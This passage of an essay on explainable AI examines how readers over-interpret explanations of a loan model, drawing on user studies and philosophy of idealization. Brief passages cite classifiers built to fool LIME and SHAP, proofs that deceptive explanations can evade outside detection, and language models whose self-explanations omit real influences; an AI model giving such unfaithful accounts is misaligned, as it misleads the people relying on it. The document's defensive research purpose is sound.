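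Earlier experiments compared specific explanation methods rather than the qualities of explanations, and their results are hard to apply elsewhere. Nofshin and colleagues note that one group found LIME best for helping people predict the effect of a change, while Hase and Bansal found another method better. They also cite a survey which found that only about a fifth of the work on measures of explanation quality had tested those measures on real users. A developer who picks an explanation method by its published score often can't know whether the score reflects how well the method works for readers.

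### Stating what an explanation covers

The simplest remedy for over-interpretation is to tell readers what the explanation leaves open. Xuan and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it by giving a warning to some readers and not others. They did include short descriptions with their explanations, describing the importance chart as showing how important each measurement was "overall" and the map as keeping all other measurements fixed. Most readers still drew conclusions that these descriptions didn't support. General warnings also had little effect on Lakkaraju and Bastani's participants, and the music listeners inferred more than their list showed, even though the list was complete.

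The note about odd apartments worked better, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested it with a proper comparison group. Unlike a general warning, it appeared beside the particular apartments where people were likely to make mistakes and identified what to look at.

The bank could apply the same idea to Dana's letter. "This letter does not list every factor" is true of almost any letter, and she can do nothing with it. "Your address also counted" corrects the false belief she would otherwise form. But to write such a sentence, the bank has to know which false belief its readers are likely to form, and it may have to ask some of them. Including the missing fact also makes the letter longer. With four inputs this adds only a few words, but with hundreds the bank couldn't correct every possible misunderstanding.

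### Giving more detail on request

Weld and Bansal propose layering, which lets readers ask for more detail. This seems to avoid the trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility, since nobody has to read more than they want. Kulesza and colleagues suggest layering as a way to offer the abstract parts of an explanation, but they didn't test it.

Their results give some reason to doubt that people would use the extra layers. Participants had all the explanations in front of them, but they mostly used the sheets about the particular song or artist and seldom used the flow chart of the whole system. Half of those who did use the flow chart described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. The chart may have helped them, or people who already understood more may have been more likely to consult it.

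Participants in the music study also had a researcher beside them who kept asking questions. Dana would have less reason to look further, because a short letter gives no sign that anything is missing. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work by Bunt and colleagues in which users had very little interest in explanations of a system they couldn't control.

The first layer also matters most because first impressions can be hard to correct. Kulesza and colleagues describe a study of a system that predicted when office workers would be available. People who saw evidence against their idea of how the system worked often tried to fit the evidence into that idea. If Dana's first letter convinces her that income decided everything, a later page about postcodes may not fully correct that impression. Layers are a good way to add detail, but the bank shouldn't leave her address to the second layer, because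 she may never open it.

### Asking readers to predict the model

A bank can test whether readers have understood a letter by asking them what the model would do in other cases, but the choice of cases is crucial. Suppose the bank tells Dana only, "Your income is too low", and then asks her about three applicants who each differ from her in one way.

| Change | What the model does | What the letter supports |
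|---|---|---|
| High income | Approves | Approval |
| Address outside the listed areas | Approves | Can't tell |
| High debt | Rejects | Can't tell |

If Dana predicts approval for the first applicant, she has understood the letter, but she may still have read too much into it. The second question tests for that. If she predicts a refusal there, she has concluded that addresses don't matter, and the bank should rewrite the letter. If the bank wrote "Your income is too low for an applicant at your address", she could answer the first two questions correctly. The test needs a "can't tell" option, because without it the bank couldn't distinguish a guess from a false belief.

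The bank wouldn't have to test the explanation on every applicant, because a small test will usually find common misunderstandings, though it will often miss rare ones. If two in five readers draw a certain false conclusion, the chance that ten test readers all avoid it is about 0.6%. If only one in twenty readers draws it, that chance is about 60%.

Passing a prediction test doesn't show that someone will use a model well or has learned its rule. People who saw the two-feature apartment model predicted it best, but seeing the weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues took the decision trees away, the students' accuracy fell, so some of their earlier success had come from looking up the answer.

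Having people make their own estimate before they see the model may help more with catching its errors. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each price before they saw anything of the model and again afterwards. People who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already noticed the strange layouts. Because these were separate experiments, something else could have caused the difference. A bank could still easily try this by having loan officers judge an application before they see the model's score.

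### From online participants to ministers

The participants in these experiments were local volunteers aged 19 to 34, psychology students and people who take online studies for small payments. None of the experiments was designed to recruit senior decision-makers, so the reasons to worry about ministers, judges and chief executives are inferred from studies of other people.

Some of what lay readers infer is reasonable. Inattention among online participants can't fully explain over-interpretation, because all 17 people in the music study also over-interpreted the explanations, in a session with a researcher that lasted up to two hours. Education helps only a little. Xuan and colleagues found that each step up in education went with about 0.17 more correct answers out of four on what the explanations left open. At that rate, going from no school qualification to a graduate degree would add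 less than one correct answer. A technical background made no statistically clear difference on these questions, and people who knew about AI were also misled in the robot experiment.

Other differences could matter more. The apartment study paid participants a flat $2.50, and none of them had money at risk. Dana has a strong reason to read her letter carefully, and a minister has advisers who can check a claim. But a minister has less time, may want a particular answer, and often reads officials' summary of somebody else's explanation. None of these experiments tested an explanation that several people had reworked. If easy texts make senior readers more confident in their own judgement, as they do other lay readers, a clear briefing could make a minister less likely to consult advisers.

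Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that developers should test an explanation on the people who will use it, with those people's goals in mind. Senior officials are hard to recruit in large numbers, but a ministry doesn't need a large experiment to test one briefing. The officials who prepare it could ask a few colleagues from outside the project to predict what the system would recommend if one fact changed, then run the system to check their predictions.

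## Telling harmless simplifications from misleading ones

People use false accounts every day without harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Underground map, which shows straight lines where the tunnels bend. The map also changes the distances between stations, so it distorts the network as well as leaving out detail. These distortions don't harm passengers who want to know where to change trains, but a visitor who uses the map to judge distances may wait for a train to a station five minutes' walk away.

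Rudin's argument that explanations of black-box models must be wrong doesn't settle whether they mislead anyone. Scientists often use deliberate falsehoods, such as a frictionless plane, to help them understand something. Philosophers call this idealization and have proposed rules for when it is acceptable. They had scientific readers in mind, so applying the rules to a bank's letter to a customer takes some care.

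### Distorting only what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. To find what does make a difference, one starts with everything that led to the outcome and keeps removing factors as long as those left still guarantee it. The factors that cannot be removed are the difference-makers, and an explanation may omit or even misstate the others.

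The standard example is the ideal gas law:

> PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its amount n and its temperature T above absolute zero, with R a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules attract each other and take up space, but in a thin gas this hardly matters. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of about 1 bar, roughly that of the atmosphere. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for both effects, gives an answer only 0.4% lower. In a quarter-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62.

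Physicists know why the law fails there because they can derive a more accurate one, the virial equation, and extend it as far as they like:

> PV ÷ nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature, and n/V measures how crowded the molecules are. In a thin gas n/V is small, so the extra terms almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law. At high pressure the terms are too large to ignore. The interactions are then difference-makers, so Strevens's rule no longer permits the assumption that they are absent. Sullivan explains that the false assumption is worth keeping for a thin gas, even though a better equation exists, because it makes plain that the interactions don't matter.

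By the same test, leaving out the postcode list is harmless in Omar's letter but misleading in Dana's. Omar's high debt is a sufficient reason by itself, so the bank doesn't need to include the list in his letter. Dana's only minimal sufficient reason is her income together with her address, so the bank can leave out her debt and her customer status but not her address.

If Omar also lacks a high income and lives in a listed area, those two facts together guarantee his refusal, as his debt does by itself. The procedure could then just as well remove his debt and keep the other two facts. Another way to find difference-makers is to ask whether changing one fact would have changed the result. By that test, nothing about Omar made a difference, because he would still be refused after any single change, including paying off his debt.

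### Distorting things that do matter

The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik allow more distortion than Strevens does. For Strevens, the false assumption about molecules signals that their interactions are irrelevant, and the explanation it conveys is true. Elgin thinks a falsehood can be part of understanding something if it is true enough for how people use it. On her view, an error of 0.4% is acceptable if it doesn't matter to the people using the law, even if it makes some difference.

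Potochnik accepts distortions of important factors if they bring out a pattern that scientists want to study. One of her examples is vampire bats. A bat that finds no food may get blood from another that has fed, and biologists model this as a repeated game in which bats do better over time by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, and population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve. But leaving out these complications makes the advantage of returning favours easy to see.

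A letter to Dana that mentions only her income fails Strevens's test. On Potochnik's account, someone could defend it as showing how income affects lending. The biologists can study whichever pattern interests them, because the bats don't rely on the explanation. The bank sends its explanation to Dana, who may act on it, so it would need a reason to put its own interests ahead of hers.

### Can a surrogate explain anything?

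Some critics say that a surrogate only rationalizes a model's decision. They argue that it gives people an illusion of understanding because it calculates its output differently from the model and sometimes gets a different answer. The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that the ideal gas law has the same two faults. It misrepresents what a gas is and gives wrong answers at high pressure, yet learning it helps students understand gases better. So these two faults alone don't rule out understanding.

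In Sullivan's summary, Fleisher also argued that explanations such as LIME's resemble good scientific idealizations in three ways. LIME's surrogate is simple enough to follow. It picks out the features that made a difference by giving the others no weight. It also focuses on one causal pattern, the effect of small changes to a single case, which is often something an applicant can act on.

This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can never explain, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. The comparison is also weakest for lay users. A physicist who reads that molecules don't interact knows this is false and infers that interactions are unimportant here. If Dana's address is missing from a list of weighted features, she can't tell whether it had no effect or was cut to keep the list short. In the surrogate that counted all 16 applicants equally, it was missing only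 because of the two-feature limit. Physicists also know roughly where their chosen false assumption fails, while someone who runs LIME often doesn't know which features its straight line will get wrong.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) had already argued that these approximations work more like scientific models than like everyday explanations. This supports Fleisher's comparison and suggests why lay readers misunderstand such approximations. Dana, for example, asked an everyday "why" and expects an everyday answer.

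Fleisher accepts that the methods may often be poorly supported in practice, and *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Fleisher 2023) counts their tendency to disagree with one another among their biggest problems. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the prevailing algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce their explanations after the fact, and think this often makes them of very little value to legislators. The charge seems fair when nothing connects an explanation to what the model does. It is harder to make against a bank that changes Dana's address, runs its model again and reports the result.

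### The Dutch nitrogen model

Scientific idealizations can fail too. Sullivan describes a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. The limit was later removed because it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

Suppose, for example, that a road and a farm each release 100 tonnes of nitrogen, and 60 tonnes from each land more than 5 km away. If a model ignores nitrogen beyond 5 km only for the road, it counts 40 tonnes from the road and 100 from the farm, which raises the farm's share from 50% to 71%. If it applied the same cutoff to both, it would miss twice as much nitrogen but still correctly attribute half to each source. However, it would be useless to somebody protecting a nature reserve 20 km away. The size of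 a model's error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'", breaks the evaluation into five parts:

- Purpose: what the explanation is for, and what it ought to be for. Dana might want to understand the refusal, contest it or get a loan next time.
- Idealization practice: how the method simplifies, and why that way of simplifying suits the purpose.
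- Ideals: the values behind the practice, such as isolating difference-makers, or giving advice that people can follow.
- Rules: tests that turn those values into something measurable.
- User-facing explanation: what readers see, and whether they understand its purpose and limits.

An idealization fails if any part of the framework falls short or the parts don't fit each other. The 5 km limit worked for quick calculation but not for sharing out blame. The last part matters most for lay users. Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its readers know enough physics to see where it departs from the truth.

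### Testing two explanations of Dana's refusal

Sullivan proposes three possible rules for checking whether an explanation meets Strevens's standard. In her notation, b is the black-box model, e is the explanation and X is the set of features in a case.

> Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x
>
> Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant
>
> Prob: the probability that the chosen rule holds is greater than a threshold t

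The Map criterion requires perfect fidelity. Elimination depends only on whether the features the explanation dropped were safe to drop, not on the explanation's own predictions. Prob is a relaxed version of either criterion.

The loan model's surrogates show that map and elimination can conflict. The income rule uses debt and income, while the two-feature surrogate fitted close to Dana uses income and address.

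| Explanation | Map: outputs matched out of 16 | Elimination, for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 15 | Fails: the model would approve her at another address |
| Surrogate fitted close to Dana | 9 | Passes: no change to her debt or customer status would get her the loan |

The explanation that does better on map is therefore the one that drops a fact Dana needs.

Neither explanation fully passes the map test, but this is a weak criticism, because no explanation simpler than the model's shortest description can match the model on every input. The ideal gas law would also fail if it had to hold at every pressure. The map test is reasonable only with a stated range of cases and a stated tolerance.

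Elimination is also incomplete until someone decides what "removing" a feature means, since a model usually needs a value for every input. If the bank tries both values of each dropped input, elimination becomes the test for a sufficient reason. But suppose the bank sets each dropped input to "no" instead, so that Dana counts as not having low debt, not being a customer or not living outside the listed areas. None of these changes can help her, so the model always rejects her, and even a letter that gave no reasons would pass the test.

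Prob again raises the problem of tolerated error. A letter that mentions only Dana's income would pass at a threshold of 80%, but Sullivan suspects that this threshold is too low for a claim about causes. She thinks a probabilistic rule may suit engineers looking for faults better than users who want the actual reason for a decision.

### Where the common methods fall short

Sullivan concludes that leading methods often fail. For methods that score feature importance, such as LIME and SHAP, she cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model. She also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who deliberately built classifiers whose most important feature both methods missed. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, so this part of her case is an inference. A classifier designed to fool LIME shows that LIME can miss a difference-maker,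 but it doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary models.

A mathematical result strengthens her case. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. They also found that methods designed for a specific task can do much better, which fits Sullivan's advice to begin with the purpose.

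Counterfactual explanations can still mislead, even though each one comes from running the model and is true. Sullivan argues that software has to select a few from a great many, and that people use them for conflicting purposes. The cherry-picked letter that left out a lender's use of a woman's sex could be acceptable as advice, since she can't act on that fact, but it is badly wrong as an account of the decision. Sullivan allows such a letter if the reader understands that it doesn't explain why the model made its decision. Since general warnings have worked poorly on readers, the lender would do better to write "Here is one way to qualify" than "We refused you because", and to give the reasons separately.

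Advice also has to be right about the world, not just the model. Dana would have got the loan with an address outside the listed areas and everything else unchanged. But if she borrows money to pay for the move, her debt may become high, and the bank will then refuse her again. Treating address and debt as independent is harmless in explaining how the model works, because the model does treat them as separate inputs, but using the same simplification to advise Dana could lead to another refusal. Sullivan wants designers of such advice to use a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, though she admits that complete causal models are far from attainable. Methods that work with uncertain causal knowledge are a possible compromise.

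An explanation that is accurate about the model can also mislead readers who take it as a claim about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a lending model that uses age only to remove the age-related part of other, more useful features. An explanation that lists age as important is true of the model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that age is directly related to default.

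Sullivan suggests, as one remedy, using several explanation methods together. Chemists similarly use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But combining methods requires a rule for what to conclude when they disagree, and several explanations may confuse a lay reader. Sullivan thinks the approach may be useful only to the engineers who audit models.

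### Why scientists can tolerate more error

Other defences of after-the-fact explanation since Fleisher's have mostly concerned scientists. Oh argues that such explanations can produce scientific knowledge if researchers treat them as approximations and test them rigorously. Boge and Mosig (2025) agree that they can help scientists understand a subject, and add that researchers should make them testable. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, however, Oh and Jin argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't justify a claim about the world. It can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from outside the model.

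These conditions are reasonable for a laboratory. A biologist whose model points to the wrong protein can discover the error by experiment and discard the idea. Dana could test the bank's explanation only by changing her circumstances and applying again. The defence of false but useful explanations in science therefore applies much less to a bank, unless the bank tests its explanation before it writes to her.

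### Who decides what makes a difference

What counts as a difference-maker depends on the question. Suppose the bank approves Dana's sister, who differs from Dana only in having a high income, and Dana's friend, who differs from Dana only in living outside the listed areas. Dana's income explains why the bank treated her differently from her sister, and her address explains why it treated her differently from her friend.

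It also depends on the range of cases considered. Changing only the address would change the decision for one in eight of all possible applicants, one in four of those with low debt, and one in two of those with low debt who also lack a high income. It would change the decision for every existing customer in that last group. The bank could truthfully call the postcode list a minor factor or a decisive one, depending on which applicants it counts.

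Whether a simplification misleads also depends on what the reader already knows. A loan officer who knows about the postcode list loses nothing if a summary omits it, but the same summary leaves Dana unaware that the list exists.

The explainer usually makes all three choices and may benefit from them. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, examine the consequences of one decision having several possible explanations. A bank that does not want to defend its postcode list can answer the question about income, count all applicants, and write for someone who only wants to know how to qualify. It may do all this without having planned it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes a grey area between honest error and deliberate deceit, in which people know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. A bank would be in that area if it noticed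 that its letters were hiding the list and kept sending them because they drew fewer complaints.

Usefulness can't settle which simplifications are harmless, because it depends on what the person wants to do. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) criticises existing methods for aiming at accurate representation when decision-makers need guidance on what to do. But Dana could earn more, move house or complain that the list is unfair, and a letter about income is useful only for the first. The bank has an interest in which action she takes, so it shouldn't decide which ones she needs to know about. European law partly limits the bank's choice by requiring the explanation to let people contest the result.

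When a letter explains one person's refusal, it makes sense to start with that person's own case. The bank should check whether changing anything the letter leaves out would have changed her result, which a model-wide average can't show.

### Checking without understanding the whole model

Nobody can call an omission harmless without knowing what the omitted detail does. Physicists could justify the ideal gas law because they had a more accurate theory to compare it with. Large black-box models have no readable theory, but their owners can run them on any input. The bank can discover that Dana's address mattered by changing the address and running the model once, even if it doesn't understand how the model works.

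Proving that an omission is harmless takes far more work than finding a harmful one. Suppose a bank's model has thirty yes/no inputs and its letter to an applicant names three of them. The other 27 can take about 134 million combinations of values. If the bank tries 3,000 of these at random and the decision never changes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand combinations would change it. But that could still be more than 100,000 combinations, and some may be close to the applicant's own details. Starting from those details, changing each of the 27 inputs alone takes only 27 runs, and changing every pair takes another 351. These runs cover the cases where the applicant is most likely to be misled, although they would miss an effect that needs three changes at once.

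Developers can also test an explanation method before they rely on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) recommends testing on artificial data for which researchers already know the correct explanation, much as anyone can check a letter against the invented loan model. A method that fails on a small known case deserves little trust on a large one, though passing doesn't guarantee it will work there. Such tests aren't yet standard. The paper also criticizes people who propose explanation methods for rarely stating what conclusions an explanation supports, and without that nobody can tell whether it has misled anyone.

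Schneider and colleagues prove that outsiders who see only a model's decisions and explanations can't catch every lie. If a deceiver reverses all of the model's decisions and supplies explanations to match, the result looks exactly like an honest account of a model trained on reversed labels. With enough knowledge of the subject, the study's detectors identified even seemingly minor deceptions in text classification with more than 80% accuracy. An applicant who receives a single letter has no such detector, so most of the checks below are for the organisation that sends the explanation, or for an auditor with access to the model.

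| Way of simplifying | What is lost | When that misleads | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for the whole model | Cases where its output differs from the model's, and the model's own route to its outputs | Its errors fall mainly on one group, or it replaces a sensitive feature with a related one | Compare outputs group by group, then change one input at a time in both |
| Surrogate for one decision | How the model treats cases unlike the one explained | A limit on length removes a difference-maker, or readers apply the surrogate to distant cases | Vary the dropped inputs and rerun the model; ask readers about distant cases |
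| Only some of the reasons | Other facts that affected the decision | Readers assume that whatever the explanation omits made no difference | Vary each omitted input; ask readers whether it mattered |
| Counterfactual advice | Reasons the person can't change, and links between inputs | Readers take the advice for the reason, or following it changes another input | Test inputs that nobody can change; work out what else the advised change would alter |
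| Higher-level description | Differences between the things it groups together | The group's name suggests the wrong content, or the description fails on new cases | Swap internal values between cases; test new inputs; ask readers what the name covers |
| Language model's self-explanation | Any influence that the model does not mention | A plausible reason takes the place of the real one | Change the suspected influence, then see whether the answer changes and the explanation mentions it |
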